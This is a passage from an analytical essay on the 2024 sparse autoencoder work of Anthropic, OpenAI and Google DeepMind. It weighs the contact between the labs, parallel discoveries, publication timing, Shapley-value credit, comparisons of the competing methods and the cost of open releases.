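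Two days after Taggart's post, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the Gated autoencoder on the same forum. In the discussion, Leo Gao wrote that OpenAI was working on related ideas, based on similar intuitions about shrinkage. He also suggested judging an autoencoder by the training compute that its errors effectively waste, a measure the June paper later used.

A careful reader in May 2024 could therefore have known that all three companies were working on sparse autoencoders and that at least two were trying to scale the method up. The main secrets were which commercial models Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen, how wide their autoencoders were, and what they had found. Step 2 holds for these final runs, but not for the programmes as a whole.

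### Contact between the teams

The OpenAI paper's acknowledgements show that the teams also talked privately. Gao and colleagues thank 19 people for discussions. Five of the 19 co-wrote Anthropic's sparse autoencoder or superposition papers: Trenton Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham, Tristan Hume, Chris Olah and Adly Templeton. Two others, Neel Nanda and Vikrant Varma, co-wrote Google DeepMind's Gated paper. Taggart is also on the list, as is Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's early work and co-wrote one of the two papers of autumn 2023.

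Bricken also gave feedback on an earlier version of the manuscript, so at least one person at Anthropic had read a draft of OpenAI's paper before its release. This is stronger evidence of contact between the labs than a general thank-you, which could refer to a single conversation at a conference. But the acknowledgements include no dates, so Bricken may have read the draft before or after Anthropic published its own paper on 21 May. It is also unclear from the acknowledgements whether the conversations changed anyone's experiments.

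The groups also had people and training in common. Cunningham, the first author of the paper Sharkey co-wrote, had moved to Anthropic. Nanda, who helped lead Google DeepMind's work, is the second author of a 2021 paper in Anthropic's own research series. The scaling analyses draw on the same earlier work. Anthropic's April note and OpenAI's June paper both cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which described how a language model's loss falls as model size, data and compute increase. Its ten authors include Tom Henighan, who later co-wrote Anthropic's note, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who later co-wrote OpenAI's paper. Two teams with this background could be expected to plot an autoencoder's loss against compute even if they had no contact in 2024.

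Gao and colleagues also borrowed directly from Anthropic. They write that they followed its April note in training autoencoders to the lowest error for a given amount of compute. Their basic autoencoders, which they compared with TopK on GPT-4, used two features of the April recipe, weighting the penalty by decoder length and increasing it gradually at the start of training. They also trained versions of the Gated autoencoder and ProLU for comparison, although both had become public only about six weeks before their paper.

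By the summer, the companies were testing or correcting one another's methods. In a June comparison, Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic tested TopK and Gated autoencoders against the standard design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite that comparison in their July paper on JumpReLU and thank Conerly for pointing out errors in an earlier version of an appendix.

This amount of contact shows that the three programmes were not isolated from one another, but it does not show that one company supplied another's main result. For example, nothing in the acknowledgements or the forum discussions suggests that OpenAI learned how to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents from Anthropic, whose own largest run left most of its latents dead.

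### Solutions the groups found in parallel

There is also good evidence that the groups solved some problems separately. For example, Anthropic's April recipe and OpenAI's paper both start the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's. Gao and colleagues call Anthropic's note "concurrent work" on this point.

That is their own account, and outsiders can't check it against internal records. It is credible because the same paper credits Anthropic with other parts of the method, including the compute-based scaling analysis and the inspiration for its remedy for dead latents. Researchers who wanted to hide Anthropic's influence would have had little reason to acknowledge it there and deny it here. The step was also a small change from public work, since Cunningham and colleagues had already used one shared matrix in 2023.

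A less familiar example concerns the strength of the sparsity penalty. Google DeepMind's April update reported that autoencoders trained with many active latents learned better directions than those trained with few, even when each reconstruction was later restricted to a small number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak penalty and removing the weaker latents afterwards was sometimes better than training with a strong penalty. They describe the April result as an independent finding.

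The clearest case is thresholding. Within three months, researchers published four activation functions that set a latent's weighted sum to zero if it is too low and otherwise leave it unchanged.

| Method | First public | Developed by | How the threshold is set | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProLU | 23 April 2024 | Glen Taggart | Learned, using an artificial gradient | TRec (2014) |
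| Gated | April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Learned, through a separate gate | JumpReLU (2019) |
| TopK | 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | Chosen for each token so that *k* latents remain | k-sparse autoencoder (2013) |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Learned, using an estimate of the average loss's gradient | TRec (2014), JumpReLU (2019) |

The similarity is mathematical as well as verbal. In *ProLU*, each latent has a weighted sum $m$ and a learned constant $b$:

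$$\mathrm{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m + b > 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $b$ is negative, this is JumpReLU with a threshold of $-b$. With $b = -1$, a sum of 2 stays at 2 and a sum of 0.5 becomes 0. A Gated encoder with shared directions is also equivalent to JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK, without an added constant in the encoder, is JumpReLU with a threshold that changes from token to token. In the earlier HTTP example, where the four weighted sums were 3, 4, 5 and 0, any threshold from 4 up to just below 5 would give the same result as TopK with $k = 1$.

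At most three of the four methods, however, were discovered independently (ProLU, Gated and TopK). JumpReLU came from the team that had developed the Gated autoencoder, and its July paper compares the new method with TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a thresholding or gating step as the "common thread" in the recent improvements.

Those three shared a starting point. In their April paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of shrinkage earlier in 2024 and say that discussions of it inspired the Gated design. Gao mentioned the same problem when he described OpenAI's work. Taggart began from a closely related fault, which is that a ReLU encoder with a non-zero constant can reproduce a concept's strength exactly at only one value. The best explanation is that the problem was public and several people then solved it in their own ways.

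The solutions also had precedents from about a decade earlier. A commenter on *ProLU* pointed out that its activation function had appeared in one of the commenter's papers ten years before. *ProLU* credits that work with introducing the idea and lists the differences. OpenAI's TopK came from a 2013 paper. These cases resemble the rediscoveries in Merton's definition, except that the 2024 researchers knew of at least some of the earlier work and cited it.

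Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank Taggart because his similar result gave them more confidence in their own. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes Merton's view that multiple discoveries help science in a similar way, by confirming that a finding is true.

In the forum discussion of the Gated paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a reader named Charlie Steiner described trying a smoother version of the same idea without getting such clearly better results. That comment is the only public record of the attempt. A list of published methods therefore includes only the groups that succeeded and chose to publish, not all those that tried.

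### Did OpenAI time its paper to follow Anthropic's?

OpenAI published 16 days after Anthropic, which is too short a time for it to have done the main work, although the gap is short enough to raise the suspicion that it published in response. Its researchers had trained many series of smaller autoencoders, written specialised software, and run the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. Wu's and Gao's comments on the forum also indicate that the project was under way before OpenAI published anything about it.

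But 16 days is long enough to finish a manuscript. In the discussion of the Gated autoencoder paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Nanda praised two of its co-authors for turning a blog post into a paper in a "two week sprint", which included rerunning all the experiments. The paper's reference list fits that account, since it includes a web page that the researchers consulted on 14 April, 11 days before the announcement.

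OpenAI's reference list also shows that Gao and colleagues were still editing their paper after 21 May, the day Anthropic published. They consulted two online sources that day and a third on 24 May. They also cite Anthropic's May paper for its count of live latents, its definition of a dead latent, and a method of finding latents relevant to a particular behaviour. They may have added a small experiment after reading it, since they tried this method on GPT-2 small, which needs little compute. But they could also have learned of the method earlier, from their conversations with Anthropic's researchers.

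The largest autoencoder in the paper never reached convergence, for lack of compute. A decision to publish early could explain this, but a conference deadline, a fixed allocation of chips, or a judgement that further training was not worth the cost could explain it equally well.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team where Gao and colleagues worked, left OpenAI in the month before the paper came out. Gao and colleagues thank both for creating the conditions for the work, and David Farhi for supporting it after they left. The departures could have delayed the paper by disrupting the team, or brought it forward if the researchers wanted to publish before OpenAI reassigned them or their computing power. The acknowledgements do not show whether or how the departures affected the date.

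Anthropic could also have timed its paper around OpenAI's. If Bricken read OpenAI's draft before 21 May, Anthropic had a reason to publish first. Neither company has publicly said that Anthropic acted on that reason, and the undated acknowledgement is weak evidence for such a specific motive. Either company may have timed its publication, but the 16-day gap could have occurred even if neither did.

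Google DeepMind also had to coordinate the release of Gemma Scope with that of Gemma 2, because an open suite is useful only if outsiders can also download the model. The 71-day span therefore depends partly on Google's schedule for Gemma 2.

### The odds of three releases within 71 days

To estimate how surprising the close dates are, suppose that three companies each publish once, on a day chosen independently and at random from a window of $T$ days. Let $r = 71/T$ be the fraction of the window that 71 days take up.

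There are two ways for all three dates to fall within 71 days. In the first, the earliest date comes before the last 71 days of the window. Any of the three companies can be the earliest, which gives a factor of 3. The earliest date falls in that part of the window with probability $1 - r$, and each of the others then has a probability $r$ of falling within the next 71 days. In the second, all three dates fall in the last 71 days, which has probability $r^3$. Adding the two gives

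$$P = 3r^2(1 - r) + r^3 = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

For a window of one year, $r$ is 71/365, or about 0.195, and $P$ is about 10%.

The result also depends on which publications count. Google DeepMind's April paper came out about 42 days before OpenAI's. Using that paper instead of Gemma Scope puts the labs' dates closer together, and dates that close are less likely to occur by chance.

| Window for publication | Chance of all three within 71 days | Chance of all three within 42 days |
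|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| One year | 10% | 4% |
| Six months | 34% | 13% |

The releases fell within 71 days of each other. This would happen about 1.2% of the time if they could have come at any time over three years, and about a third of the time if something had confined them to the same six months. The dates are therefore roughly 28 times as likely under the six-month assumption as under the three-year one.

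The obvious reason the papers came out so close together is that they followed the same public result. Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, with a working method and an explicit call to try it on larger models. Anthropic's May paper came 230 days later, OpenAI's 246 days and Gemma Scope 301 days. Before October 2023, few groups had reason to use large amounts of compute on the method, so the papers were never very likely to be spread over three years.

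The calculation still cannot distinguish a trigger from other causes. Dates also cluster when groups exchange ideas, because solutions spread quickly, and a company that publishes in response to a rival creates a cluster deliberately. The formula assumes that the three dates are independent, which is the point in dispute. People also notice a cluster only after it has formed and then choose which publications to include, which makes almost any coincidence look more significant than it is.

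The dates also cannot show when the projects began, because a publication date depends on when the work started, how long it took and how long its release was delayed. A company that began in October 2023 and needed eight months would publish in June 2024. So would a company that began in March 2024 and needed three months, or one that finished in February 2024, months before the other two, but waited four months for approval.

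None of the papers gives a starting date for its project. Gao and colleagues cite a 2016 essay on a related subject by Gabriel Goh, the co-author who suggested TopK, but his earlier interest doesn't establish when the project began. Nor does the two-week sprint behind the Gated paper, which covered only the last stage of the work.

The public dates leave out programmes that never published. If six companies had tried the method and three had given up or kept their results secret, the dates would be the same. The history of science has well-known examples of hidden work. *Classics in Historiography of Science* mentions Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again.

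### Would each result have appeared anyway?

Step 3 makes a claim about what would have happened without one of the companies, and it belongs to a respectable tradition. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person made is unusual and needs explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes one of Merton's arguments, that scientists worry so much about being first because they expect that someone else would otherwise make the discovery. A discovery with one author is then one that others would have made too if it had not been published first.

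This hypothesis is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. The close dates of 2024 can be explained as a multiple discovery. If only Anthropic had published, a supporter of the hypothesis could say that it had made the discovery before the other labs could.

Larger samples offer a better test. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) examined more than 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that independently replaced the same earlier reference in later citations, which it treated as a sign that they did the same job. The results supported Merton's central claim that discoveries arise from their historical context, but they did not fit his statistical model, a Poisson distribution, in which very large numbers of simultaneous discoverers are rare. The actual distribution had a long tail, so some discoveries had far more finders than the model predicts. A general tendency towards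 simultaneous discovery therefore does not show how many groups were ready to make any particular discovery.

This case only partly met Merton's conditions. The knowledge was public after October 2023, but applying it to a frontier model also required access to the model's weights and a lot of compute, and few organisations had both. Merton's account also requires an appreciable number of investigators, and Anthropic estimated that the whole field had about 50 full-time positions, a third of them at Anthropic. With so few people, losing one team could have mattered much more than it would in a large field.

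The answer also depends on what we imagine removing. If Anthropic had merely withheld its May paper, OpenAI's would almost certainly still have appeared, because most of the work must have been complete by then. Anthropic's paper did not depend on OpenAI's, which came later, and Google DeepMind had said it intended to scale the method before either paper was out. The close dates therefore support step 3 if only one publication is withheld, at least for the broad finding that the method works on large models.

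Without Anthropic's whole programme, there would also have been no *Towards Monosemanticity*, no monthly notes for Google DeepMind to replicate, and no April scaling analysis for OpenAI to follow. Cunningham and colleagues' paper would still have given other groups a working design in September 2023, so large sparse autoencoders might well have appeared eventually. But the dates of the 2024 releases don't indicate when, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been drawing on Anthropic's work for months.

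## How much each release added beyond the others

If any one of the 2024 papers had not been published, the broad finding would still have stood, but the papers were not interchangeable. How much credit each lab deserves depends on what counts as the same result and how to divide credit for a result that two labs reached.

### One shared result and several separate ones

| Contribution | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
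|---|---|---|---|
| Large autoencoder on a frontier model | Yes (Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents) | Yes (GPT-4, 16 million latents) | No |
| Causal tests and safety-relevant latents on a frontier model | Yes | No | No |
| Training recipe | L1 penalty weighted by decoder length | TopK with AuxK | Gated, then JumpReLU |
| Scaling laws | Best width and training length for a budget; how common a concept must be to get a latent | Error from width and L0 together; effect of the language model's size | No |
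| Quality measures | Specificity scores for chosen latents | Lost pretraining compute, probes, precision and recall, ablation sparsity | Blinded human ratings of competing designs |
| Usable weights | None | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 |

Only the top row contains the same result twice. All three labs proposed training recipes and ways to judge latents, but these differed, so if one lab's version had been missing, the other two could have filled only part of the gap. In later work on scaling, for example, Michaud and colleagues cite both Anthropic and OpenAI for the power law that relates error to width, but only Anthropic for the finding that autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, which their favourable case reproduces.

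Even the results in the top row match only loosely. Either paper shows that the method works on a frontier model, but of the two, only OpenAI's shows that it can work without wasting most of the latents, since 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were dead. OpenAI's success also made it less likely that Anthropic's depended on some peculiarity of Claude.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, treated the achievement as joint. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he wrote that the field had made very significant progress on superposition over the past year, and he gave four papers as examples: the two from Anthropic, the one by Cunningham and colleagues, and OpenAI's.

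### Three measures of credit

Let $N$ be the set of all contributors, and let $v(S)$ be the value of what exists if only the contributors in the set $S$ do their work. For the shared result, $v$ is 1 if Anthropic or OpenAI publishes, and 0 if neither does.

The leave-one-out contribution is what would be missing without one contributor:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Without Anthropic, OpenAI's paper still supplies the result, so Anthropic's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. OpenAI's is 0 for the same reason. But without either lab the result is missing, which is a loss of 1, so the labs' individual contributions add up to less than their joint contribution.

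Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates this with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each have a leave-one-out contribution of zero, because each would have invented it without the other. The measure can also give too much credit. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors each pay half the cost of a project worth 15 units. The project would fail if either withdrew, so each is credited with all 15, for a total of 30.

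The essay recommends the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i) \big]$$

Anthropic and OpenAI can arrive in two orders. Anthropic adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, ½, and OpenAI's is the same. The shares always add up to the total, and contributors who play the same part get equal shares. A contributor who never adds anything gets zero, as Google DeepMind does here. The order in which the labs actually published doesn't affect the shares.

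The third measure, time brought forward, does use the dates. It is the gap between the day a result appeared and the day it would have appeared without one contributor. If Anthropic's May paper did not affect when OpenAI published, Anthropic brought the shared result forward by at most 16 days. The figure would be lower if another group would have published in between, and higher if Anthropic's paper led OpenAI to publish sooner.

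| Measure, for the shared result | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Time brought forward | At most 16 days | 0 days | 0 days |

All three measures depend on how the result is worded. If the result is "sparse autoencoders work on models with several billion parameters", Google DeepMind's April paper also shows it. Each lab's Shapley value is then a third, and only Google DeepMind's release made the result available sooner.

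Measuring how much sooner a release made an idea available also does not account for quality. Taggart published ProLU two days before Google DeepMind announced the Gated autoencoder. By this measure, Taggart brought the idea of a learned threshold forward by at most two days, and Google DeepMind did not bring it forward at all, even though the Gated design performed better in OpenAI's tests.

The separate contributions are easier to count because only one lab made each of them. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic and OpenAI both produced a shared result worth 4 units, and that each also produced 3 units that no other lab did. Each lab's leave-one-out contribution is then 3, so 4 of the 10 units are credited to neither. The Shapley value splits the shared 4 units equally, which gives each lab 3 + 2 = 5 and credits all 10 units.

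A Shapley value divides credit for finished work, but it can be a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose a third company in early 2024 knew that two others were certain to deliver a result worth 6 units. Repeating that result would give the company a Shapley value of 2, while a project worth 1 unit that nobody else had planned would give it only 1. But the repetition would add only confirmation and the other project would add 1 unit, so leave-one-out is the better guide in this case.

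### Removing Anthropic's earlier work as well

These calculations assume that OpenAI's paper would have been the same without Anthropic's work. This assumption is much less reasonable if Anthropic's whole programme is left out than if only the May paper is left out, because Gao and colleagues took their baseline autoencoder and one of their two scaling analyses from Anthropic's earlier work.

One way to test how much this matters is to let $q$ be the share of the result that OpenAI would have delivered by June 2024 without any of Anthropic's work. Anthropic alone still delivers 1, and so do the two together. The measures become

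$$\mathrm{LOO}_{\text{Anthropic}} = 1 - q, \qquad \phi_{\text{Anthropic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{OpenAI}} = \tfrac{q}{2}$$

With $q$ = 1, each lab still has half. With $q$ = 0.6, Anthropic's share rises to 0.7 and OpenAI's falls to 0.3.

Nobody can measure $q$, but some evidence suggests it was well above zero. TopK came from a 2013 paper, OpenAI had its own frontier model, and OpenAI used the L1 autoencoder it took from Anthropic as a baseline, which its main method replaced. The scaling analysis is harder to discount, because it helped OpenAI study large runs systematically.

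Anthropic also depended on OpenAI. Its automated tests of interpretability, in which a language model explains a unit and then predicts its activations, follow a procedure that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace to OpenAI's 2023 work on explaining neurons. If Anthropic would have delivered a share $a$ without OpenAI's work, its Shapley value is $(1 + a - q)/2$. This value depends only on the difference between $a$ and $q$, so two labs that depended on each other equally would each get half.

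A more detailed model includes Cunningham and colleagues, whose September 2023 design OpenAI could have used if Anthropic had never published one. Suppose Anthropic could have reached the result alone, and OpenAI could have reached it only with a design from one of the other two groups. The three groups can be added in six orders, and each group's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it completes the result. Anthropic completes the result in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the two orders where Anthropic comes last, the group that comes second completes it, which is OpenAI in one order and Cunningham's group in the other. The shares are therefore two-thirds for Anthropic and one-sixth for each of the others.

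Anthropic's leave-one-out contribution is still zero in this model, because the other two together could have replaced it. The gap between zero and two-thirds shows that a leave-one-out figure is a poor measure of a contributor's part in the work.

One weakness of the Shapley value is that it changes with how contributors are counted. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity raises a vaccination rate by sending reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary. There is no rule for deciding whether Anthropic's 2023 paper, April notes and May paper are one contribution or three. An equal split best describes the May and June papers, but Anthropic's share should be larger for the work that led up to them.

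### What a lead of 16 days is worth

In April 2024, a month before Anthropic's paper, John Wentworth asked other forum users for examples of highly counterfactual discoveries, meaning ones that nobody else was close to making. One suggestion was Claude Shannon's information theory, whose closest precursor Wentworth placed 20 years earlier. Wentworth argued that a discovery someone else would soon have made probably had little counterfactual impact, and by that standard a lead of 16 days counts for very little.

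One reply defended the value of small leads. Suppose science makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year from then on, and each can only come after the one before it. Making one discovery a year early then moves all the later ones forward too, so the world is $1 billion better off in every following year. On the same assumptions, a 16-day lead is worth 16/365 of that, or about $44 million a year.

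The argument works only if later discoveries depend on the earlier one, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind was waiting for Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet. It fits *Towards Monosemanticity* better, which all three labs built on.

According to the same reply, it is hard to verify that a discovery had only one author, because competitors who were close behind may never publish once someone else has. This applies to the separate rows of the table. For example, Anthropic is the only lab listed for causal tests on a frontier model, but OpenAI could have run similar tests on GPT-4, and had less reason to after 21 May.

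A short lead can still matter a great deal for reputation if readers give most of the credit to whoever comes first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much credit the first team gets in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Researchers upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both had uploaded the same or a very similar structure before either version became public, so the losing team had finished its work without seeing the winner's.

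They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all structures. The losing projects were only 2.6% less likely to reach publication, but their papers received 21% fewer citations over the next five years. This gave the losing paper 44% of the pair's total citations, which is far from winner-takes-all. The penalty was also much smaller than the 59% predicted by the 822 structural biologists who answered a survey.

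Most of the citation penalty arose because losing papers appeared in less prominent journals. When Hill and Stein controlled for the journal, the difference in citations fell to 4%. Citations also depended on the labs' reputations. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Hill and Stein's study of races to publish protein structures excluded pairs released less than two weeks apart, so the papers on Claude and GPT-4 would only just have qualified. The 44% figure probably overstates what OpenAI lost by coming second. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own work, so no editor could demote the later paper. A second paper on a protein is also largely redundant because the protein has only one correct structure, whereas OpenAI's paper contained a training method and scaling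 laws that Anthropic's did not. The protein teams were usually unaware of each other, and fewer than 14% of losing papers released within a month of the winning paper cited it, but OpenAI's paper cites Anthropic's.

Hill and Stein also looked at teams that lost earlier, after collecting data but before uploading a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost late, and they tended to add more structures and analysis of what the protein does. Gemma Scope is similar in that it came last and was broader, rather than larger, than the other releases. But the similarity does not show that the rival papers changed Google DeepMind's plans.

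### Tests of the competing methods

The training recipes are the contributions that researchers can compare most directly. In 2024 each lab tested the others' methods against its own.

OpenAI compared TopK with the basic L1 design, ProLU and Gated. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than the basic design and ProLU at the same L0, and about as well as Gated. Its advantage over the basic design grew with the number of latents. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK also degraded the model's predictions the least. Gao and colleagues concluded that it performed best overall.

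Correcting the shrinkage in trained autoencoders closed only part of the gap between the basic design and TopK, so TopK had also learned better directions or chosen better latents. Google DeepMind had found much the same for the Gated design in April.

The interpretability comparison covered only TopK and the basic design. Token-pattern descriptions of TopK latents captured more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as descriptions of the basic design's latents, with only slightly lower precision.

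In Google DeepMind's July tests, JumpReLU beat Gated and at least matched TopK. The tests used autoencoders with 131,072 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 8 billion tokens. JumpReLU also took less computation, since TopK must find the largest values on every token and Gated needs an extra term in its loss. Besides the human ratings, Gemini Flash, a smaller Google model, explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and predicted their activations. The average score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs.

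OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that its own newest method matched or beat the others. This could happen without bias, since a team knows how to tune its own method and the later team can choose a design after seeing its rival's results. Google DeepMind tried to be fair to TopK by training it with OpenAI's remedy for dead latents. It left out ProLU because OpenAI had already shown that ProLU was weaker.

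Most of the new designs had come from outside Anthropic. In their August 2024 notes, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were unsure whether the reported gains were real. The new methods control L0 more directly than the L1 penalty does, so they might score better on plots of L0 against error without producing better latents.

The researchers built two tests that did not use L0. In one, Claude wrote two sentences that differed only in whether they contained a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers picked latents that were active on only one of the sentences. Claude then read other examples of text that activated the latent and guessed which of the two sentences had activated it. In the other test, Claude saw examples for two latents and decided which of them a new passage would activate. High scores mean that a latent's examples reliably show what it responds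 to.

The researchers compared six designs with about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized model. All the new designs beat Anthropic's standard one, but the team thought its tests could not distinguish among the new designs. The researchers suggested that ease of use and reliability at larger scale might matter more than the remaining differences. Even the tanh penalty, which had produced uninterpretable latents in earlier work, did about as well as the rest.

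This is the most useful of the three comparisons for dividing credit, but it has limits. The researchers kept only the scores that improved as the training loss of their standard autoencoders fell, because they already believed that lower loss meant better latents. They also tested each new idea in their own training setup instead of the original one, and trained on 400 million tokens, a twentieth of what Google DeepMind used.

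The labs that ran these tests all had their own methods to compare. SAEBench, a benchmark published by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing architectures. Its results showed that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. This weakens any ranking based on reconstruction alone, and with it most of the evidence for TopK and JumpReLU.

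In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) used SAEBench to test their autoencoders for absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Training on more varied activations improved reconstruction, but absorption got worse in the two wider sets of autoencoders.

### Which methods researchers kept

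If a method was a real contribution, others should still be using it after the first comparisons. Some borrowing began within weeks, when Google DeepMind replaced the L1 penalty in its Gated design with Anthropic's length-weighted version and found that it no longer needed to resample dead latents.

Anthropic has continued to develop sparse autoencoders. By January 2025 it had moved from the plain L1 design it used on Claude 3 Sonnet to one that combined its tanh penalty with JumpReLU. In its notes for June 2026, Anthropic describes a "turn-averaged" version from its fellows programme.

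Outside the labs, TopK and the methods derived from it have been the most visible. One of these, BatchTopK, adapts OpenAI's TopK rule to select the largest values across a whole batch. After training, it can use one fixed threshold for all latents, much as Google DeepMind's JumpReLU uses a threshold for each. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is one of BatchTopK's three authors.

The paper by Koriagin and colleagues, who work at the Russian companies Yandex and T-Tech, illustrates practice in late 2026. They used BatchTopK for their main experiments on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used ordinary TopK for a set of Qwen models to save computation, and checked one result with JumpReLU. None of their experiments used the L1 design of 2023. Researchers have continued to use that design in simpler settings, such as the artificial shapes on which Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders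 in 2025.

Koriagin and colleagues' results also show why a method's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. With 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK and TopK both explained about 68% of the variance in the activations. JumpReLU explained 76%, but it used about 100 active latents, so it can't be compared with the other two at equal sparsity. Koriagin and colleagues decline to rank the three methods. Researchers may prefer TopK because they can set the number of active latents in advance, or because OpenAI published working code, but neither reason implies that its latents are better.

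A method's adoption is also weak evidence of what would have happened without it. TopK and JumpReLU were both years old by 2024, and three groups arrived at thresholds that spring. If OpenAI had never tried TopK, researchers might now be using a descendant of the Gated design with similar results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added evidence that these old functions work on language models, along with the remedies and gradient estimates needed to train autoencoders with them.

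Counting the methods in use also favours the labs that published methods. Anthropic's most distinctive contribution in May 2024 was evidence about one model, such as the finding that clamping a latent made Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam email. Such evidence can influence what researchers study, but it isn't a method they can use in their code. Nor can they reuse Anthropic's autoencoder, because the company kept its weights private.

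## Whether open releases changed who could do the work

A public autoencoder is of little use without the language model it decomposes and software that connects the two. The 2024 releases made only some of these available, so their effect depends on which ones outsiders lacked.

### Four barriers

Let access to a model mean the ability to run new text through it, read its latents, change one of them and observe the result. A researcher who wants to do this needs the model's weights and some tools, meaning software that passes activations to an autoencoder and displays what comes out. The researcher also needs trained autoencoders or, if nobody has published any, enough computing power and storage to train new ones. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

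$$\text{access} = \text{weights} \wedge \text{tools} \wedge (\text{trained autoencoders} \vee \text{computing power and storage})$$

Published autoencoders help only if the model's weights are also public, and they are most helpful to people who could not have paid to train their own.

| Release (2024) | Model's weights | Trained autoencoders | Computing power and storage | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
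| Anthropic, May | Closed | Closed | Scaling trends that save trial runs | Browser for example texts |
| OpenAI, June | Closed for GPT-4; GPT-2 small already public | Open for GPT-2 small only | Faster training code | Training code, viewer for GPT-4's latents |
| Google DeepMind, July and August | Open | Open | Users of the suite need little | Tutorials, Mishax, online demonstration |

Anthropic's release did not lower the first two barriers. OpenAI's release gave outsiders autoencoders for a 2019 model that already took little compute to study. Only Google DeepMind's release met every condition for a recent model, partly because another part of the company had released the model's weights openly. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024), the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 came out in June 2024 and the 2B version on 31 July, the day of the Gemma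 Scope announcement.

People outside the three companies did much of the work on tools. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertised that users could explore Gemma 2's latents without writing code. They did this on Neuronpedia, which Google did not build. Google DeepMind thanks Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges for the Neuronpedia demonstration, other software and help with teaching material. Bloom's software library SAELens loads a published autoencoder in a few lines of code. Google recommends SAELens for its newer suite, and its instructions still use one of Bloom's sets of GPT-2 autoencoders as the example.

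The field started out small and concentrated. By Anthropic's estimate in April 2024, only about 33 full-time posts were outside Anthropic, including those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The following month, a commenter on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper remarked that independent researchers could run some of the experiments that critics were asking for, but not the scaling experiment. The estimate describes the concentration well, but it is a poor measure of what changed later, because a count of full-time posts leaves out most of the students and people on short research programmes, who had the most to gain from free autoencoders.

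### The price of building a suite

A rough price shows how far Google DeepMind was right that the cost of "a comprehensive suite" limited research outside industry. It rests on three assumptions:

- A rented processor performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs 2.50 dollars an hour.
- Storage costs 20 dollars per terabyte per month.
- Training GPT-3 took six operations for each of its 175 billion parameters on each of 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ in total.

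Gemma Scope used at least 20% of that last figure, which comes to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.15 \times 10^{23}}{2 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 87{,}500 \text{ processor-hours}$$

or about 220,000 dollars.

| Item | Amount | Rough price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Training one autoencoder of width 131,072 on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations | 160 |
| Running Gemma 2 9B to produce those activations | 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations | 500 |
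| Storing those activations | 115 terabytes | 2,300 a month |
| Computation for all of Gemma Scope | 6.3 × 10²² operations | 220,000 |
| Storage for all of Gemma Scope | 22,500 terabytes | 450,000 a month |

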